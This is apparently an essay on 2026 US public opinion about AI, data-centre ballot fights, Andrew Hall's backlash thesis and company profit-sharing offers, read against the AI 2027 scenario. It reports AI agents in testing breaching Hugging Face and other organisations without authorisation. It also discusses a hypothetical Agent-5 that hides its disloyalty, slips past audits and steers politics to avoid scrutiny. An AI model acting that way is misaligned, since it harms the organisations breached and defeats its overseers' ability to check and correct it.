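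People who benefit from AI do not reliably have a good opinion of it. According to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 45% of voters under 30 said in January that AI had helped them and 28% that it had harmed them, while most voters overall had noticed little difference. Yet in October, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. In Fox News' May poll, 69% of young voters called regulation urgent, compared with 84% of the oldest. This is slight evidence that people who gain from AI press officials less, although young people may just expect less from government. In a spring survey by Chapman University, frequent users worried less about AI, but Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that this may only be because enthusiasts use it more.

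### The security incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also disclosed that its systems had breached three organisations during tests. Like the October leak in AI 2027, these incidents gave the public concrete evidence that AI systems could do things their makers had not authorised.

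The polls show little change in opinion afterwards. One of the earlier figures below comes from a Gallup poll on data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026).

| Opinion | Before July 2026 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is moving too fast | About 60% of voters, January (Fox News) | 64% of adults, October (Los Angeles Times) |
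| Opposed to a data centre nearby | 70% of adults, May (Jones) | 72% of adults, October (The Pulse of NH) |
| Technology is the top problem | Under 1%, May and June (Gallup) | 1%, August and September (Gallup) |

The pollsters used different wordings and samples, so differences this small mean little. Opposition was already so high that it had limited room to grow. The incidents may have changed which dangers people think of. In the Ipsos sample, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, a larger share than for any other danger reported, but there is no matching figure from before July.

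Few Americans named AI as the top problem, and competition from other concerns explains this better than contentment does, since the public was gloomy about the economy. In September, 10% of Americans named immigration as the top problem and 7% named war in the Middle East. Nyhan similarly argues that allegations are less likely to grow into scandals in busy news weeks.

Some officials responded. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. An official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. President Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives in September and said that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according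 to The Pulse of NH. Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. He could therefore ignore a majority for some time, much as the President does in AI 2027, even without a contented public to protect him.

### Voting on data centres

Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that the side opposing data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

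The ballot results exaggerate how widespread opposition was. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required approval or changed zoning rules. Places where residents already object are also more likely to hold such votes. But opposition was common elsewhere too. In an NBC exit poll cited in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community.

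The issue's effect on the election for Congress, which the Democrats won, is harder to judge. In the same exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote and another 33% called them a major factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. The results can both be right, because a voter who considers several issues major may still name the cost of living or corruption when asked what mattered most. Buchanan's respondents still wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres after the election, as well as on health insurers and drug companies.

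Politicians had noticed the anger before election day. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres, although the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a real moratorium. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania also grew more sceptical of data centres, and he won. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI political groups struggled to turn spending into victories. One network, Leading the Future, had launched with about $100 million from Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman.

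So public pressure changed what some officials said and did during an investment boom, but the complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and jobs. People in Buchanan's focus groups described data centres as "soulless" buildings where hardly anyone works, and some feared more surveillance. Blocking a data centre does not reveal what an AI intends, but voters could still slow down an AI like Agent-5, which needs a great deal of computing power and many factories, for reasons unrelated to its loyalty. The effect may be small if developers go elsewhere. Analysts in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expected tighter regulation, few broad bans, and projects moving to other states.

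### Why Hall expects fury

Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford University, thinks this is mild compared with what a real loss of jobs would bring. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, he considers an economy that grows rapidly while many people lose their work. Most people suffer together in an ordinary recession, and even the rich lose money, but in jobless prosperity those without work would watch others become enormously wealthy. He argues that they would be furious at being shut out and might stop the boom altogether. Hirschman's drivers in the tunnel get angry for much the same reason.

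Hall distinguishes this backlash from the anxiety that polls already record. In a backlash, people also make concrete demands for punitive policies, and he saw few such demands in May. In a Fox News poll the previous month, at most 1% of voters named AI in response to an open-ended question. He also used AI coding agents to collect AI-related bills from state legislatures over three years. Most of the bills on work would limit how employers monitor staff or use software to decide whom to hire and fire, and none addressed mass displacement. Regulation drew support from both parties when the questions were broad, but more specific questions divided them.

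Hall predicts that the backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public clearly blames AI. The number comes from research on presidential elections, which found that the President's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. A two-point rise before 2028 would therefore reduce the Republican vote by about two points, enough to have reversed the result in 2024. Hall expects a rise of five or six points to bring the party a crushing defeat. He considers the 10–20% unemployment that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of to be far outside the range of the data.

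The anger could also spread well beyond the unemployed. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that recessions shift far more votes than the number of people directly affected can explain. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later suggested that this happens because people judge the national economy by how others like them are doing. A nurse with a secure job, for example, might vote differently because her brother can't find work.

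### Problems with the two-point threshold

Hall calls the threshold arbitrary. It rests on elections in which unemployment usually rose while growth fell, so it may reflect voters' anger about both. The record of the Latin American presidents partly supports him, since unemployment made scandals more damaging to them and growth did not clearly protect them. Still, no modern democracy has had mass unemployment during a boom on this scale.

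Unemployment may also be the wrong measure. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast unemployment of only 6% in 2030 if AI progressed rapidly, compared with about 5% in their general forecast. They expected a larger fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. People who stop looking aren't counted as unemployed, so a country could lose many jobs without crossing the threshold, especially if a generous basic income removed the need to look.

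The midterms have also weakened Hall's claim about timing. Candidates who demanded a moratorium on data centres, a concrete and punitive measure, won major offices without any large rise in unemployment. In May Hall attributed such opposition largely to residents not wanting an ugly or noisy neighbour. That is partly right, but voters' views on data centres and on AI are connected. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good tended to oppose having a data centre nearby. Hall can reply that AI still came last in Buchanan's poll, and that the largest demands have yet to come.

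### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed ways to share the gains from AI. In an April 2026 paper on industrial policy, OpenAI suggested, according to Hall, a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a national wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, and a tax on robots. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has compared the package to the New Deal. In its October 2025 paper, Anthropic raised the possibility of sovereign wealth funds, taxes on computing power, and help for workers who lose their jobs to automation, modelled on existing help for workers who lose them to foreign trade.

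OpenAI has also discussed giving the public a 5% stake in the company, according to a Financial Times report that Ma (2026) cites in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income*. Altman's proposal would have other AI companies give similar stakes, but it is unclear whether they would agree. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $150 for each American. That is a small fraction of the $3,284 that Alaskans received in 2022, and the shares would pay out much less than their value each year. The stake would become important only if OpenAI grew enormously; at a value of $20 trillion, it would be worth about $2,900 a person.

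Hall thinks such offers will fail because the companies are making them before the public has decided what it wants. He compares them to a settlement that one side proposes before negotiations begin. In his view, major American social contracts came out of conflict. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while strikes and popular movements threatened something more radical. Hall expects that by the time people lose their jobs, they will demand bans on AI in some industries, a say for workers over automation, and far higher taxes.

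In the 1880s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health, accident and old-age insurance, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. The insurance lasted, but the socialists' share of the vote still rose from 6% in 1881 to 20% in 1890. Alaska's dividend was also created by a governor, and residents now defend it fiercely. A benefit introduced by those in power can therefore gain legitimacy once people rely on it, but as Bismarck found, they may still oppose the person who introduced it.

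Low trust in AI companies puts them in a worse position than a governor. Even so, Americans do not want to exclude the companies from decisions about AI. In the May Fox News poll, 54% of voters said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 51% said the same of the federal government.

### Sharing the gains or buying consent

The companies may mean what they say. They expect AI to cause harm and are proposing taxes that they would have to pay. A company that only wanted to avoid blame could deny that jobs were at risk, but Amodei has said that they are. Hall calls the policy work serious even though he rejects its conclusions. The economist Nouriel Roubini thinks some such arrangement is inevitable. He told Bloomberg that AI and robots would replace a large part of the population over the next 20 to 25 years, and that the government would then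 have to tax the winners or own part of their companies. He considers this forecast optimistic because he expects growth to reach 10% a year by 2050.

The offers could also be an attempt to buy consent. Hall writes that the companies want to preserve their position after the disruption. In the webinar Mills covered, Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, said that AI leaders ask for regulation but do not want much of it. A public stake would give the government a financial interest in the companies it is supposed to oversee, so a strict rule that hurt their profits would also cost the Treasury money. Citizens with shares might become protective of those profits too, just as Alaskans watched their dividend more closely than their legislature.

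A company may have both motives. As with Agent-5's generosity, the money alone is not enough to tell them apart. A company's willingness to let outsiders inspect its systems on terms it does not control would be better evidence, because a company with something to hide would have much more to lose from such an inspection than an honest one.

Hall would prefer the companies to measure job losses now and promise payments that start automatically if unemployment reaches an agreed level. Such a promise is more credible than a general one, but it gives a company a reason to understate the job losses it causes. Hall also wants independent government statistics, which would help. He also imagines an automated system that continually audits the companies. That system would be worth little against an AI like Agent-5 unless the auditors could build and check it without the AI's help.

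### A boom without customers

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) imagines a worse outcome, in which there is soon no prosperity to share. The financial research firm published it that February, written as a memo dated June 2028, and calls it a scenario rather than a prediction. Companies replace office workers with AI and profits soar. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. The displaced workers spend less, so businesses that sell to them lose money and replace more of their own staff with AI.

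Companies keep spending more on AI through all this because it saves them money. In the memo's example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples, but its total costs fall from $105 million to $90 million. The workers who lose their jobs are mostly well paid, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so their cutbacks hurt the economy badly. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and share prices have fallen 38% from their peak.

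The memo calls the early gains "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in national statistics but never reaches most households. This can't go on indefinitely, because if households buy less, output will fall unless companies, the government or foreigners buy more. In the scenario, output does fall, and the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. The memo therefore describes jobless prosperity only for the first year or so, followed by something closer to an ordinary depression.

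The public in the memo behaves as Hall would expect. Protesters block the entrances of OpenAI and Anthropic for three weeks, while Congress argues over bills to pay displaced workers and give households a share of AI profits. Republicans call the payments Marxist, and the left suspects the companies of helping to write their own tax. The protesters are angry about jobs and inequality, and nobody in the memo asks whether the AI is loyal to its makers, so even a collapse doesn't bring the scrutiny that would have exposed Agent-5.

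### How Agent-5 could avoid the backlash

The two scenarios differ most sharply on taxes. CitriniResearch points out that the US government depends heavily on taxing people's pay, so in its scenario revenue runs 12% below forecast in early 2028, just as more people need help. In the race ending, tax revenue grows as fast as the economy. That would require shifting taxes from wages to AI profits very quickly, against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world.

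AI 2027 has a good reply to this and to Hall. Both he and CitriniResearch assume people will work out redistribution through ordinary politics, which is slow and full of conflict. Agent-5 could draft the tax law, predict who would object, and negotiate with all of them at once. It would also have OpenBrain's support. If the money arrived before people felt the loss of their wages, few would be shut out of the boom, and Hall's main reason for expecting fury would disappear. The payments would come from an elected government, so his doubts about the legitimacy of company offers would apply less. Uruguayans liked their government better after it sent them money they had not bargained for.

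The reply is weaker on timing. The backlash of October 2027 comes before unemployment has risen much, so Agent-5 starts with an angrier public than Hall's rule would predict. By mid-2028 many people are losing their jobs, and the presidential election is that November. Even excellent management would have to work within about a year, on people who distrusted AI before it took their jobs.

If it failed, voters could punish the President's party severely. But they would be removing only the officials they could see, and the new President would still have Agent-5 as an adviser.
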